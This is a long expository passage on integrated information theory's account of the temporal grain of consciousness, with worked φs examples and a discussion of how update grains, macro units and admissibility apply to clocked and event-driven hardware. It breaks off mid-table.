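# The temporal grain of consciousness in integrated information theory, and what it implies for clocked and event-driven hardware

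## What integrated information theory says about time

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. It identifies consciousness with the degree to which the parts of a physical system, taken together, causally constrain their own past and future. According to the theory, whether a brain or a machine is conscious depends on how its parts affect one another and what state they are in, not on how intelligent it is. Brains and computers change on many timescales at once, but IIT implies that only one of these timescales belongs to the conscious system itself.

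### From experience to cause and effect

IIT starts from experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain and ask which of its processes give rise to experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), the reference statement of the current version, begins with the fact that experience exists and lists five properties, called axioms, that it takes to be true of every conceivable experience. An experience exists for the one who has it (intrinsicality), is this particular experience (information), is a whole that cannot be divided into separate experiences (integration), contains what it contains, neither less nor more (exclusion), and has an inner structure (composition).

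Each axiom has a corresponding postulate, which states a requirement on the substrate of consciousness. The substrate is the set of units that someone could in principle manipulate and observe. In IIT, a thing exists physically if it can change other things and other things can change it. Nothing more is meant by "physical", and this ability is called cause-effect power. The postulates require that a conscious system's cause-effect power act on the system itself and be specific, unitary, definite and structured.

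The step from axiom to postulate is what Albantakis and colleagues call an inference to a good explanation, rather than a deduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* notes that critics can challenge this step, since epiphenomenalists accept that experience exists but deny that it has any effects. The same article uses a digital camera as an example of a system that lacks integration. Each light sensor responds to the scene without affecting the others, so the picture is information for whoever looks at it but not for the camera.

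### A circuit of three gates

A circuit of three gates shows how the theory quantifies these requirements. Gate A takes the value that gate B had one step earlier. Gate B goes to 1 only if A and C were both at 1 one step earlier. Gate C keeps its value. In this example, all three gates are currently at 1.

To find out how the gates can affect each other, an experimenter sets the circuit to each of its eight possible states in turn and records what follows. The results form the transition probability matrix (TPM), which gives the probability of each next state from each present state. The experimenter has to intervene because someone who only watched this circuit would see three gates always at 1, with no sign that A and B depend on each other.

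If A and B are the candidate for a conscious system, C is a background unit. Its present state sets the conditions under which A and B act, but C adds nothing to their causal power. C's state can still determine whether A and B form a loop. When C is 1, B copies A, so A and B swap values at every step. When C is 0, B goes to 0 whatever A does, which breaks the loop. *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) lists the supply of oxygenated blood and the state of sensory relay cells in the thalamus as likely background conditions for the human brain.

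System integrated information, φs, measures how much of the pair's power over itself exists only when the pair is taken as a whole. Calculating it involves cutting connections between the parts, putting random noise on the cut wires, and comparing the system before and after the cut. For effects, the formula is φe = p · log₂(p / p′), where p is the probability that the present state brings about its effect and p′ is the same probability after the cut. A matching expression covers causes, and φs is the smaller of the two results. In the example, p is 1. Noise on one wire lowers the probability to 1/2, a loss of one bit, and noise on both wires lowers it to 1/4, a loss of two bits. The theory uses the partition that loses the least information per connection cut. Here the partitions tie at one bit per wire, and the tie goes to the one with the larger absolute loss, so φs is 2.

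No other candidate scores as high at this step. A and B each score 0 alone, because each one's next value depends entirely on the other. All three gates together also score 0, because A and B never affect C and cutting C's inputs therefore changes nothing. If no coarser description of the circuit scores higher than the pair either, A and B form a complex, a set of units with higher φs than every valid system that overlaps it, at any grain. In IIT, a complex is a substrate of consciousness. C would form a tiny complex of its own, with φs of 1.

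The difference in φs between candidates can be smaller than this. Albantakis and colleagues analyze a system of three units that respond with some randomness, in which a pair has the highest φs at 0.17, compared with 0.13 for all three units and 0.04 for one member of the pair.

φs decides which system is conscious. A different quantity, Φ (structure integrated information), stands for how much consciousness it has. To obtain it one goes through all subsets of the complex, records the cause and the effect that each subset specifies (a distinction) and the overlaps among them (relations), and adds up their integrated information. In the pair, A has its cause and its effect in B, and B has both in A. That makes two distinctions worth 1 each and two overlaps worth 1 each, so Φ is 4. The sum grows at an extraordinary rate. By the upper bounds that Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information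 Theory*, give for a complex of n units, five units allow up to 31 distinctions and about two billion relations.

A simple machine can have a high Φ. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) contains a proof about a ring of identical gates. At each tick, a gate turns on if an odd number of gates among itself and the next two clockwise were on, and turns off otherwise. If the ring has at least eight gates and the number of gates is not a multiple of three, no part of the ring is more integrated than the whole, and Φ is extremely large.

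### Why exclusion covers time

All the figures for the three gates assume that the circuit is recorded at every step. Someone could equally record it at every second step. With C at 1, the pair then behaves as follows.

| A and B now | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Over two steps each gate gets its own value back, so the last column describes two independent gates. The φs calculated from this two-step table is 0 for the pair and 1 for each gate alone, even though the wiring is the same. IIT's rules for coarser units are stricter than skipping every other state, so the two-step table is not a serious candidate for the circuit's grain, but it does show that whether there is one system or two can depend on the length of the step.

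The exclusion postulate addresses this ambiguity by requiring that a substrate of consciousness specify its causes and effects as one definite set of units, neither less nor more, and that its units, their updates and their states each have a definite grain. My visual experience includes the left and the right of the scene in front of me but not what lies behind my head, and the set of neurons underlying it should be equally definite. But a set of neurons alone does not determine a TPM. Albantakis and colleagues note that one could follow the same neurons over microseconds, milliseconds, seconds or minutes, and each choice gives a different TPM, with its own φs. *Integrated information theory*, an independent review (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), likewise lists three grainings on which every result of the theory depends: the time difference between past, present and future states,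 the division of matter into components, and the choice of which states of a component to tell apart.

If several of these descriptions counted at once, a single brain would have one experience per workable timescale, and the causal power of the same neurons would be counted in each, which IIT forbids. Tononi and Boly grant that many time constants, such as those of ion channels, cell membranes or whole responses, help neuroscientists describe how the brain works. On their view, only one grain also contributes to what it is like to be that brain.

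The principle of maximal existence, "what exists is what exists the most", determines a system's grain. Among candidate systems that share units, only the one with the highest φs exists as a conscious entity, and the same comparison applies across grains. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026), the current account of how to find a system's grain, defines a complex as a system with higher φs than any overlapping system at any grain, not just its own.

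The theory relies heavily on this principle, which is an addition to the axiom. The axiom holds that experience is definite but does not specify which quantity makes it so, and Albantakis and colleagues offer the principle as a good explanation without claiming to derive it. Barrett and colleagues remark that even the axiom is not obvious from introspection, though they find it a reasonable assumption. Tononi's earlier encyclopedia article, *Integrated information theory*, described consciousness itself as definite in "spatio-temporal grain". In IIT 4.0 the axiom no longer mentions time, and Albantakis and colleagues count the feeling of time among the properties that an experience could lack. They instead infer a definite temporal grain for the substrate.

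IIT has the advantage of a rule for choosing the temporal grain. The framework in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) also requires the relevant grain to be an intrinsic property of the system, but its results apply only once someone has fixed a grain, and it leaves open which criterion to use.

### Clocks and events

Computer hardware raises the question of grain unusually clearly, because engineers time circuits in two different ways. In a clocked (synchronous) circuit, used in nearly all conventional processors, a shared signal rises and falls at a fixed rate. The storage elements take new values once per clock cycle, and the logic gates switch and settle in between. An event-driven (asynchronous) circuit has no shared clock signal, and each part acts only when a signal arrives from another part. Many neuromorphic chips, which contain circuits for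 model neurons and synapses, are at least partly event-driven and pass brief pulses, or spikes, between model neurons.

A one-gigahertz processor goes through a million clock cycles in a millisecond, and many gates switch within each cycle. If it simulates a brain in real time, each simulated millisecond takes a million cycles, and a slower simulation takes more. The gate update, the clock cycle and the simulated millisecond are all candidates for the temporal grain of the physical machine, and whether the machine is conscious according to IIT may depend on which of them yields the most integrated information. IIT's mathematics also assumes that all the units of a substrate update together in discrete steps. A clock cycle is an obvious candidate for such a step, but in an event-driven circuit without a clock, it is not clear at the outset what a step would be.

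The update grain is the number of micro updates, the finest steps in which the parts change, that make up one state of a unit. Marshall and colleagues avoid the phrase "over time" for this because their framework does not need spacetime to be fundamental. Processor speed, by contrast, is measured in cycles per second. If a processor's clock rate is halved but its gates still compute the same functions, every entry in its step-by-step TPM stays the same, and so does φs. The grain would be the same number of updates but would last twice as long.

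The duration of an experience is a separate matter. A listener hears the last few notes of a melody together, within one short present. Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024), in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, cite estimates of a few hundred milliseconds to three seconds for this felt present, and of a few tens of milliseconds for the shortest instant within it. They attribute the whole felt present, including its order and flow, to the causal structure of a system in a single current state, and conjecture that its substrate consists of chains of neurons with a preferred direction. If they are right, a present that feels two seconds long does not require an update two seconds long. Earlier statements of IIT made this distinction less clearly. Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, quote one in which each experience encompasses "a hundred milliseconds or so", and object that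 most research on the experienced moment gives longer figures.

Researchers dispute much of this, including IIT's claim to give a complete account of the physical basis of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues think the approach has promise, but they argue that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and point out that nobody has computed it for one.

To find the grain of a system, one must first choose the micro units and the micro update and establish the TPM at that level. One then builds the coarser units that the postulates allow, each of which joins several micro units, several updates or both. Next, one computes φs for every admissible system at every grain and finds the maximum. The result needs to be checked against the human brain because, as Tononi and Boly acknowledge, the evidence for the theory must ultimately come from adult humans. After that, one can ask the same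 questions about a clocked computer that simulates a brain and about a chip whose parts update only when events occur.

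## Choosing the finest units and the finest update

Coarse units consist of finer ones, so the search for a system's grain starts with the TPM of its finest parts. Marshall and colleagues hold that a physical system at its finest level simply is its TPM, with no underlying mass, charge or spin.

### Two states and a complete table

A micro unit has exactly two states, "this way" and "not this way". A part with a third state would need an internal mechanism to distinguish the three, and that mechanism would consist of finer parts. Extra states would also let a single unit contain any amount of hidden causal power. Likewise, if someone could intervene halfway through the update, the first half would count as a finer update.

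With n units there are 2ⁿ possible states, and the TPM holds a probability p(u′ | u) for each present state u and next state u′. Because these are probabilities under intervention, the TPM also covers states that a processor never visits in normal use. For instance, if the processor's designers ensured that two control lines are never high together, the TPM still needs a row for that case, and the experimenter fills it in by forcing both lines high.

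IIT also requires conditional independence:

p(u′ | u) = ∏ p(u′ᵢ | u)

Here u′ᵢ is the next state of unit i. The formula means that, given the whole present state, the next state of one unit carries no further information about the next state of another. Three gates can therefore be described with 24 probabilities (three for each of eight states) instead of 64. Albantakis and colleagues connect the formula with the idea that a physical unit is something one can manipulate and observe independently of the others. Marshall and colleagues describe it as a ban on "instantaneous causation".

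If two units remain correlated after we account for the whole present state, the description is missing something. The units may share a cause outside the table, such as a dip in the supply voltage that makes both gates fail at once. Adding a unit for that cause would fix this. Or the step may be so long that one unit acts on the other before it ends, in which case the step should be shorter.

### When the step is too long

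Suppose gate A feeds gate B, and B feeds gate C. B copies A correctly nine times out of ten, and C always copies B correctly. One step lasts long enough for a signal to pass through both gates. If A starts at 1, B and C each end the step at 1 with probability 0.9. Both end at 1 with probability 0.9 too, because C always matches B, whereas the probability would be 0.81 if they were independent given the starting state. With a step half as long, B acts in one step and C in the next, and the excess correlation disappears.

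Digital gates almost never fail, though, which weakens the test considerably. When every outcome has probability 0 or 1, the product formula holds for a step of any length, even if the resulting table misrepresents the wiring. Take three gates in a ring, where B copies A, C copies B and A copies C. If someone records the ring only every second step, A's value ends up in C, C's in B, and B's in A, so a wiring diagram drawn from these records has all its arrows reversed. If they record it every third step, each gate has its own old value back, and the table shows no connections between the gates.

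Finding the finest step in a reliable circuit requires intervention. If forcing a gate to a different value partway through a step changes how the step ends, that step is not the finest one.

### Transistors, gates and clock cycles

A digital chip has three obvious candidates for the step. The clock cycle is the longest, at 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for a one-gigahertz chip. A single logic gate typically responds in a few picoseconds to tens of picoseconds, and the transistors inside it switch even faster.

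Using the clock cycle as the update gives the tidiest table. The units are the storage elements, and each one's next value depends only on the present values of the storage elements and on input from outside the chip. But a signal may pass through a dozen or more gates within a cycle, and intervening on one of those gates in time could change what the storage elements take in at the end. By IIT's standard of manipulation, the cycle is therefore too long for a micro update, though it may still serve as a macro update.

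Adding the gates to the table does not help if the step is still a full clock cycle. New inputs overwrite each gate's starting value before any storage element reads it, so the gates appear to have no effects. The clock also appears to have none, because its signal, sampled once per cycle, always has the same value. Its effects on other parts show up only with a shorter step.

A gate's output is either high or low, which makes the gate a natural binary unit. If all gates were equally fast, each signal would pass through exactly one gate in a time step of one gate delay, and the TPM would match the circuit diagram. In practice, the delay depends on the type of gate, the length of the wire, the number of gates being driven and the temperature, and it often differs between a rising and a falling output.

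Gates are not the finest parts either. A simple inverter contains two transistors and a standard NAND gate four, and one could in principle set each transistor separately. Transistors are themselves made of atoms and electrons. The two-state description also begins to fail at time steps much shorter than a gate delay, because the voltage on a wire takes time to climb from low to high. If the wire counts as "low" until it crosses a threshold, the chance that it crosses in the next picosecond depends on how long it has already been climbing, and a single binary unit does not record that. Several binary units could store the voltage more precisely, but someone would have to decide how many to use.

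Gate-level models are a compromise. Albantakis and colleagues accept the same compromise for causal models in general, which in practice capture what matters for the question at hand but are "neither complete nor atomic."

### Unequal delays and irregular events

All units in a TPM update together, but some may keep the same state while others change, and there are several ways to represent gates of different speeds.

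One way is to add delay units. Suppose two gates feed each other, one with a delay of 20 picoseconds and the other with a delay of 30. A step of 10 picoseconds fits both, making the delays two and three steps long. The next state may depend only on the present one, so relay units must hold each signal while it is in transit. The faster gate needs one relay unit and the slower gate needs two, which makes five units and 32 states in all. If the slower gate takes 31 picoseconds instead, the longest step that fits both delays exactly is one picosecond, and the same circuit needs 51 units and has more than two quadrillion states.

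Adding relays enlarges the table and can also affect φs, because IIT treats every unit as a possible member of a complex. Each relay should therefore stand for something physical, such as a stretch of wire whose state could be set independently. Relays also pass on every pulse, however brief, whereas a real gate filters out pulses much shorter than its delay.

Spikes that arrive at arbitrary times may have no common step. Each arrival can be rounded to the nearest step, but two spikes that fall within the same step then become simultaneous and lose their order. Shorter steps make such collisions rarer but require more relays.

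Another method avoids relays and keeps the table small by giving each gate a probability of responding at each step and otherwise leaving its state unchanged. With one-picosecond steps, a gate whose average delay is 20 picoseconds responds with probability 0.05 per step. However, the model replaces a nearly constant delay with a widely varying one, and about one response in twenty takes longer than 60 picoseconds. This suits events whose timing is random, but for a reliable gate it adds randomness that the hardware does not have. Randomness lowers φs because the formula multiplies by the probability of the specified effect.

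In event-driven hardware, counting each event as one step, instead of using a fixed duration, breaks conditional independence. Suppose two gates copy each other, with A at 0 and B at 1, and chance decides which acts first. If A acts, both gates end at 1. If B acts, both end at 0. Each gate ends at 1 half the time, so by the product formula they should differ half the time, but they never do. An extra unit that records which gate's turn it is and connects to every gate could restore independence, but it would bring back the shared clock.

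### What happens as the step shrinks

A pair of gates illustrates how very short steps affect the numbers. At each step, each gate copies the other with probability ε and otherwise keeps its own state. The calculation that follows covers only the effect side. A full φs calculation also requires the causes, all the partitions and the rival sets of units.

Both gates are on, and each stays on whether it copies the other or keeps its own state, so the pair remains on with probability 1. If random noise replaces the connection from B to A, A still keeps its state with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it takes a random value, which is 1 half the time. A therefore ends at 1 with probability 1 − ε/2, and the loss is −log₂(1 − ε/2) bits.

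Gate A can also be a candidate on its own, with B as a background unit that is on. Replacing A's previous value with noise makes the probability that A ends at 1 fall from 1 to (1 + ε)/2, a loss of 1 − log₂(1 + ε) bits.

| Probability of copying per step (ε) | Bits lost with noise on one connection | Bits lost with noise on one gate's own past |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
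| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.986 |

At ε = 1 these are the two gates that swap values at every step, and neither gate's state affects its own next state. At ε = 0.01 each gate is close to an isolated memory cell. Once ε is small, halving the time step roughly halves both ε and the loss from cutting a connection. The gates still influence each other over a hundred steps, but the micro-level calculation covers only one step. At ε = 0.01 each gate alone scores far higher than the pair, and including the causes does not change that ranking.

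Marshall and colleagues report a similar effect in a simulated system of four units. When one unit raises its vertical neighbor's probability of turning on by 0.01, the two together have a φs of 0.005, less than one of them has alone. When the increase is 0.25, the pair has a higher φs than either unit alone. The researchers vary the strength of the connection rather than the length of the step, but a shorter step weakens a probabilistic connection in the same way. Updates that span many short steps follow separate rules and may recover some of the lost interaction.

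The loss also depends on the choice between relays and probabilities. For a gate with a 20-picosecond delay and one-picosecond steps, the probabilistic model gives ε = 0.05 and a loss of about 0.04 bits per connection. In a chain of reliable relays with every unit on, noise on any one connection causes a loss of one full bit with the same step size. The losses differ by a factor of 27, although both models describe the same hardware with the same average delay.

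### Whether a finest step exists

This would matter less if there were an agreed smallest step. In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) argued more broadly that the mathematics of IIT 3.0, the previous version of the theory, does not apply to physical systems in general. One of the three faults they listed was that the theory's measure of distance between probability distributions had several equally reasonable alternatives. This objection is now much weaker, because IIT 4.0 uses a different measure, which Albantakis and colleagues present as the only one that satisfies three stated requirements. Barrett and colleagues have since raised the other two objections against IIT 4.0 as well.

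The first of these concerns continuous quantities. IIT assigns equal probability to all states of a system before calculating what the present state rules out. No such uniform distribution exists for a quantity with no fixed limits, such as a neuron's membrane potential. One could divide the range into discrete levels, but Barrett and Mediano ask for a principled way to do so, and for a proof that Φ does not grow without bound as the levels become finer. Chips are easier than neurons here because the power supply keeps voltages within a narrow range. Dividing that range into levels is still a problem, since engineers chose the threshold between 0 and 1 for their own purposes.

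The remaining fault is that a coarse description can violate the Markov property even when a finer one does not. A TPM requires this property, which means that the next state depends only on the present one. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a random walk, a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If only whether the number is above a threshold is recorded, the probability that it stays above cannot be calculated, because it depends on how far above the number is. Averaging over the possible values would require a uniform distribution, and none exists because the number has no upper limit. They argue that a single grain of this kind leaves Φ undefined, because IIT takes the maximum over all grains.

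The procedure in *Intrinsic units* partly answers this, although Marshall and colleagues do not present it as a reply. They derive the coarse transition probabilities from the micro TPM rather than from the coarse records. They put the micro units with equal probability into every sequence of states that counts as the given coarse state, then average the results. Suppose a four-bit counter moves up or down by one at random and stays put when it cannot go further. The coarse state "above 7" covers the values 8 to 15. The counter can leave this range only from 8, and it does so half the time, so it stays above 7 with probability 15/16. This makes the coarse table well defined. Barrett and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that nobody has ever investigated how to maximize over grains, although Marshall and colleagues have tried their procedure only on systems of up to eight units.

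But the procedure works only if the micro level is finite and has the Markov property, so the same objection applies to the micro level. Barrett and Mediano observed that successful theories of large-scale physics use continuous fields, and suggested that a formula for the information in a field would remove the need to choose a grain. They did not count continuous time among the three faults they identified, but Barrett and colleagues make this a separate objection. IIT requires discrete units and discrete time steps, whereas general relativity, electromagnetism and the standard model of particle physics describe fields that change continuously. Space and time may be discrete at the Planck scale, where quantum gravity matters, but fields describe the physics at every observable scale. In a chip, the signal on a wire is a change in the electromagnetic field. If time is continuous at every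 scale, any time step can be halved, and the losses in the two-gate example shrink toward zero without reaching a final value.

In IIT, the micro grain is the finest grain that can be manipulated and observed. Albantakis and colleagues list this "atomism" among the theory's methodological assumptions and describe its atomic units as hypothetical. The assumption could hold even if the best equations treat time as continuous, because there could still be a shortest stretch of time that any intervention can single out. But it is unclear what "can be manipulated" means. If it means manipulable with present instruments, a better probe would change the finest grain of a chip, even though IIT holds that what a system is for itself does not depend on observers. If it means manipulable in principle, physics has to supply the limit, and IIT has not yet derived its discrete steps from physics.

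Quantum mechanics also challenges conditional independence, since the joint behavior of entangled particles is not the product of what each does separately. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), in *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism*, extend the independence condition to allow for entanglement and rewrite IIT's information measure for quantum states. Their results match the classical ones for systems with a classical counterpart, so the theory does not require the product formula in its classical form. The extension covers only the integrated information of a mechanism, a subset of a system's units, and leaves the φs of a whole quantum system for later work. It also applies to finite-dimensional systems such as quantum logic gates, which turn an input into an output in a single step, so it does not determine how long the finest step of a continuously changing field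 would be.

Barrett and Mediano mention a more radical option, Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how fast a system produces new information. It takes the least upper bound over all grains and still has a definite meaning for ergodic systems, those whose long-run statistics do not depend on where they start. Barrett and colleagues suggest another radical option, that the theory may have to work with the structure of the present state alone. That would remove the need for an update grain, but it would be hard to reconcile with the theory's equation of existence with the power to cause and be caused.

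For now, any φs for a chip depends on an assumed micro level. Calculations that start from logic gates can compare the gate level with every coarser one, but they cannot rule out a higher φs at a finer level. By the exclusion postulate, a higher value there would override their result.

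## Building units that span several updates

Once the micro units and micro update are fixed, the next step is to search for coarser units. A bit in a processor's register, for example, depends on several gates and lasts for many gate delays. *Intrinsic units*, by Marshall and colleagues, sets out the conditions under which IIT can treat such a bit as a single unit.

### What makes up a macro unit

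A macro unit has a set of micro constituents, which are the micro units inside it, and an update grain τ, which is the number of micro updates its state covers. It also has a mapping g, which assigns 0 or 1 to every sequence of states that the constituents can go through in τ updates. Finally, it has a share of the background units, which may carry its influence to other units. This share matters only when τ is greater than 1, because a background unit cannot receive a signal and pass it on within a single update.

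Over two updates, a single gate can go through the sequences (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1). One possible mapping assigns 1 only to (1,1), so the macro unit is on only if the gate was on both times. Another assigns 1 to (0,1) and (1,1), so only the latest value counts. A third could assign 1 to (0,1) and (1,0), so the macro unit would be on only if the gate changed.

With |V| constituents there are 2^(τ|V|) possible sequences, and the mapping can send each one to 0 or 1. Two of these mappings are useless because they give every sequence the same value, which leaves 2^(2^(τ|V|)) − 2 candidates.

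| Constituents | Updates (τ) | Possible mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 2 | about 10⁷⁷ |
| 1 | 100 | a number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits |

The last row is roughly the case of one gate over one clock cycle, if the cycle takes 1,000 picoseconds and the micro update takes 10. According to IIT, the correct mapping is whichever one gives the complex the highest φs, regardless of what an engineer thinks the gate is for. Trying every mapping is feasible only in the smallest cases. For macro units with four constituents and a τ of 2, Marshall and colleagues test one promising mapping and note that others might do better.

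Macro units have only two states, for much the same reason as micro units. Suppose a macro unit made of two gates had four states, one for each combination of the gates' values. It would be the two gates under another name. Their separate effects on the rest of the system would count toward its cause-effect power, but no partition could test how integrated the two gates are, because partitions cut only between macro units. The macro-level measure would therefore include causal power that belongs to the micro level. Experimenters can still describe a neuron by its firing rate or a register by a 64-bit number. Marshall and colleagues object only to treating such a many-valued variable as one unit of a conscious system.

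### Averages and black boxes

Earlier versions of the procedure used narrower families of mappings. Erik Hoel and colleagues grouped similar units and averaged over them, which they called coarse-graining. The macro state then depends on how many constituents are on, not on which ones. For two gates A and B, the mapping "on if both are on" is a coarse-graining, but "on if B is on" is not, because it treats the two gates differently.

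Averaging works for groups of near-identical parts, but it would lose the differences between the parts of a neuron or an adder circuit, which do different jobs. For such cases, *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2016) takes the state of the macro unit from a single output element at the end of the macro update and hides everything else inside a "black box". One simple example is an XOR gate, which turns on if exactly one of its two inputs is on, with a copying element on each input wire. A signal takes one update to cross the copying elements and another to pass through the XOR gate, so over two updates the three elements together act as one XOR gate with a built-in delay.

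Both methods are now special cases, because g can be any non-constant function of the constituents' recent history. The mapping that Albantakis and colleagues outlined in IIT 4.0 was more limited, because it takes a single state of the constituents rather than a sequence.

The current framework also lets units in the same system have different update grains, whereas the black boxes of 2016 all had to share one. In one system that Marshall and colleagues tried then, ten boxes needed two micro updates and five needed four, and Φ was 0 because there was no common timescale on which every box affected others. Now each unit can keep its own τ, so the "next state" in the TPM can be two micro updates ahead for one unit and four ahead for another. This qualifies the claim that a conscious system has one definite grain in time, because that definite grain may be a list of update lengths, one per unit.

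### A window that slides

A macro unit's state depends on the last τ micro updates, up to the current one. This window moves forward with every micro update, so the macro state can change at each one. The following table shows a gate over six updates and a macro unit that is on when the gate has been on for two updates in a row.

| Micro update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
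| Gate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Macro unit (τ = 2) | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gate has the same value at updates 2 and 3, but the macro unit does not, because the gate's history differs. The window does not have to line up with clock ticks, so even a window exactly one clock cycle long covers parts of two cycles at most instants.

The macro TPM, by contrast, uses windows that do not overlap. It gives the probability of each macro state over the next τ updates, given the macro state over the last τ. Its entries come from the same equally weighted interventions as in the four-bit counter example.

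Suppose the gate keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each update and flips otherwise. If the macro unit is on, the gate is now at 1, and the chance that it stays there for two more updates is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the macro unit is off, the gate went through (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1). It is now at 0 after either of the first two sequences and at 1 after the third. The chance that it will be at 1 for both of the next two updates is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if it is now at 0, and 0.81 if it is now at 1. The average over the three sequences is 0.33.

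Observing this gate without intervening would give about 0.16 instead of 0.33. The gate seldom flips on its own, so it rarely produces the sequence (0,1), which makes up a third of the intervention. The macro TPM therefore need not match observed frequencies, even before any correction for shared parts.

The sliding window is also relevant to a problem raised in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (2025). In hindsight, several micro updates merge into one macro update and no longer exist separately for the system, yet each was the present when it occurred. The article calls for a more detailed account of how updates are grouped as they occur. The window provides part of that account by fixing which updates count at each instant. But if τ is 8, successive windows share seven of their eight updates, and it is less clear whether the system could have a new experience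 at every micro update or only at every eighth. Marshall and colleagues expect experience to change only when the units of the complex change state "at their intrinsic update grain", which fits either reading.

### Units built from other units

Macro units can be constituents of still coarser units. Marshall and colleagues call these constituents meso units, but they are formally the same as macro units. If a meso unit spans four micro updates and a macro unit spans two meso updates, the macro unit spans eight micro updates (τ = 8).

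Intermediate levels reduce the number of mappings to search. Four gates over one update allow 65,534 mappings. If the gates first form two pairs (the meso units), each pair has 14 mappings, and so does the macro unit built from them, which makes at most 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 combinations. But the macro unit can then respond only to distinctions that its meso units preserve. If one pair is on only when both of its gates are on, the macro unit's state cannot depend on which gate was off.

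The search starts with the micro units and finds the groups that qualify as units. These can be constituents in the next round, and the search repeats until no new units appear. It must end because units in a system may not overlap and the number of micro units is finite. Marshall and colleagues conjecture that such hierarchies help large systems to be complexes, since large groups of fine units are seldom well integrated.

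### The admissibility test

Without some restriction, one could pick any scattered set of gates, choose a clever mapping and call the result a unit. Albantakis and colleagues warned that this would "make something out of nothing." They proposed applying IIT's postulates to the unit as well as to the system, an approach the 2026 framework works out in full. The unit's constituents, treated as a system, must have a φs above 0. This φs must also exceed that of every valid system built from only some of the constituents at a temporal grain no coarser than the unit's. Marshall and colleagues call a group that meets both conditions "maximally irreducible within".

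They illustrate the test with the four-unit system described earlier, a square of units all at 0. Each unit turns on with probability 0.05, plus 0.05 if it is already on and 0.6 if its horizontal neighbor is on. They ask whether two vertical neighbors can form a macro unit.

By itself, each micro unit has a φs of 0.024, which is the smaller of its effect and cause values. With its neighbors off, a unit at 0 stays there with probability 0.95, and a unit at 1 goes to 0 with probability 0.90. These probabilities average 0.925, so the effect value is 0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.925), or 0.037. The cause value is only 0.024 because a unit now at 0 is almost as likely to have been at 1 a step earlier as at 0.

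Without connections between vertical neighbors, each vertical pair has a φs of 0 and fails. With the weak connection (0.01), the pair's φs is 0.005, lower than a single member's 0.024, so the pair also fails. With the strong connection (0.25), the pair passes.

The test compares a group's φs with that of the units and smaller groups within it, so a φs of 0.005 can be enough. In another example, each of two units behaves roughly like a noisy AND gate that takes its own value and its neighbor's as inputs. Their φs together is also 0.005, but when both are off, each scores 0 alone because its own value makes no difference to what it does next, so the pair passes. A group of four units with a φs of 0.020 fails because it contains two pairs that each score 0.044.

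A unit must have higher φs than anything inside it but, unlike a complex, it doesn't need higher φs than the larger groups that contain it. If that were required, a unit could never be part of a complex, because the complex must have higher φs than its parts. Several overlapping groups may therefore qualify as units, and the complex is made up of those that maximize the φs of the whole system.

Under the current rules, each macro unit must pass its own irreducibility test before the system is tested, and the system is partitioned only between units. This corrects a flaw in the 2016 method, black-boxing, which tested only the whole system for irreducibility and so had to place the partitions between micro elements, often cutting through a macro unit. Those partitions kept people from assembling an integrated system out of unconnected parts, but they contradicted the idea that the system exists,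 for itself, as a set of macro units.

A later revision of φs could greatly affect the test. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system has causal power over itself only if it leaves itself alternatives. They cap φs at −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the present state leads to its effect, and apply a similar cap to causes. When p is 1, the cap is 0, so the φs of the two gates that swap values at every step would drop from 2 under the 2023 formula to 0.

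Mayner and colleagues repeat the test on the noisy AND pair and find that the pair passes at every noise level they consider, although the noise level affects whether the macro unit or the micro pair has the higher φs. They do not apply the test to reliable digital gates. But if a group needs a φs above 0 to qualify, and every group of perfectly reliable gates has a φs of 0, a circuit made of such gates has no macro units. Real gates occasionally fail, but at an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ updates, the cap is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ bits, so whether a group of gates qualifies as a unit would depend on comparing extremely small numbers.

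### Parts that two units share

Over several micro updates, one unit can affect another through intermediaries. IIT restricts this because it does not allow a micro unit's causal power to count twice within the same system. Two macro units may not share constituents or use the same background unit to carry their effects, and a constituent of one may not serve as an intermediary for another. If U is the set of a macro unit's constituents and W is its share of the background, the sets U ∪ W for any two macro units must be disjoint. The rule applies only within a complex, so two separate complexes may rely on the same background.

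To enforce the rule, the calculation modifies the micro TPM separately for each macro unit whose next state is being computed. That unit's constituents keep all their inputs. The constituents of every other macro unit become random noise after the present instant, so they cannot pass anything on. A background unit assigned to a macro unit keeps its inputs from that macro unit and from the other background units assigned to it, and noise replaces its remaining inputs. If a background unit is not assigned to any macro unit, noise replaces all its inputs. Background units start in their actual present state and then change from update to update, whereas the 2016 method held them fixed.

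For example, suppose two memory cells, A and B, have no direct connection but share a relay, R. At each update, each memory cell either keeps its own value or takes R's, with equal probability. R takes either A's value or B's, also with equal probability. Each memory cell has a φs above 0 by itself, so it can be a unit. With a τ of 2, a signal has time to go from A through R to B, or from B through R to A. The table shows how much changing one cell's starting value from 0 to 1 raises the probability that the other cell is at 1 two updates later.

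| Relay belongs to | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
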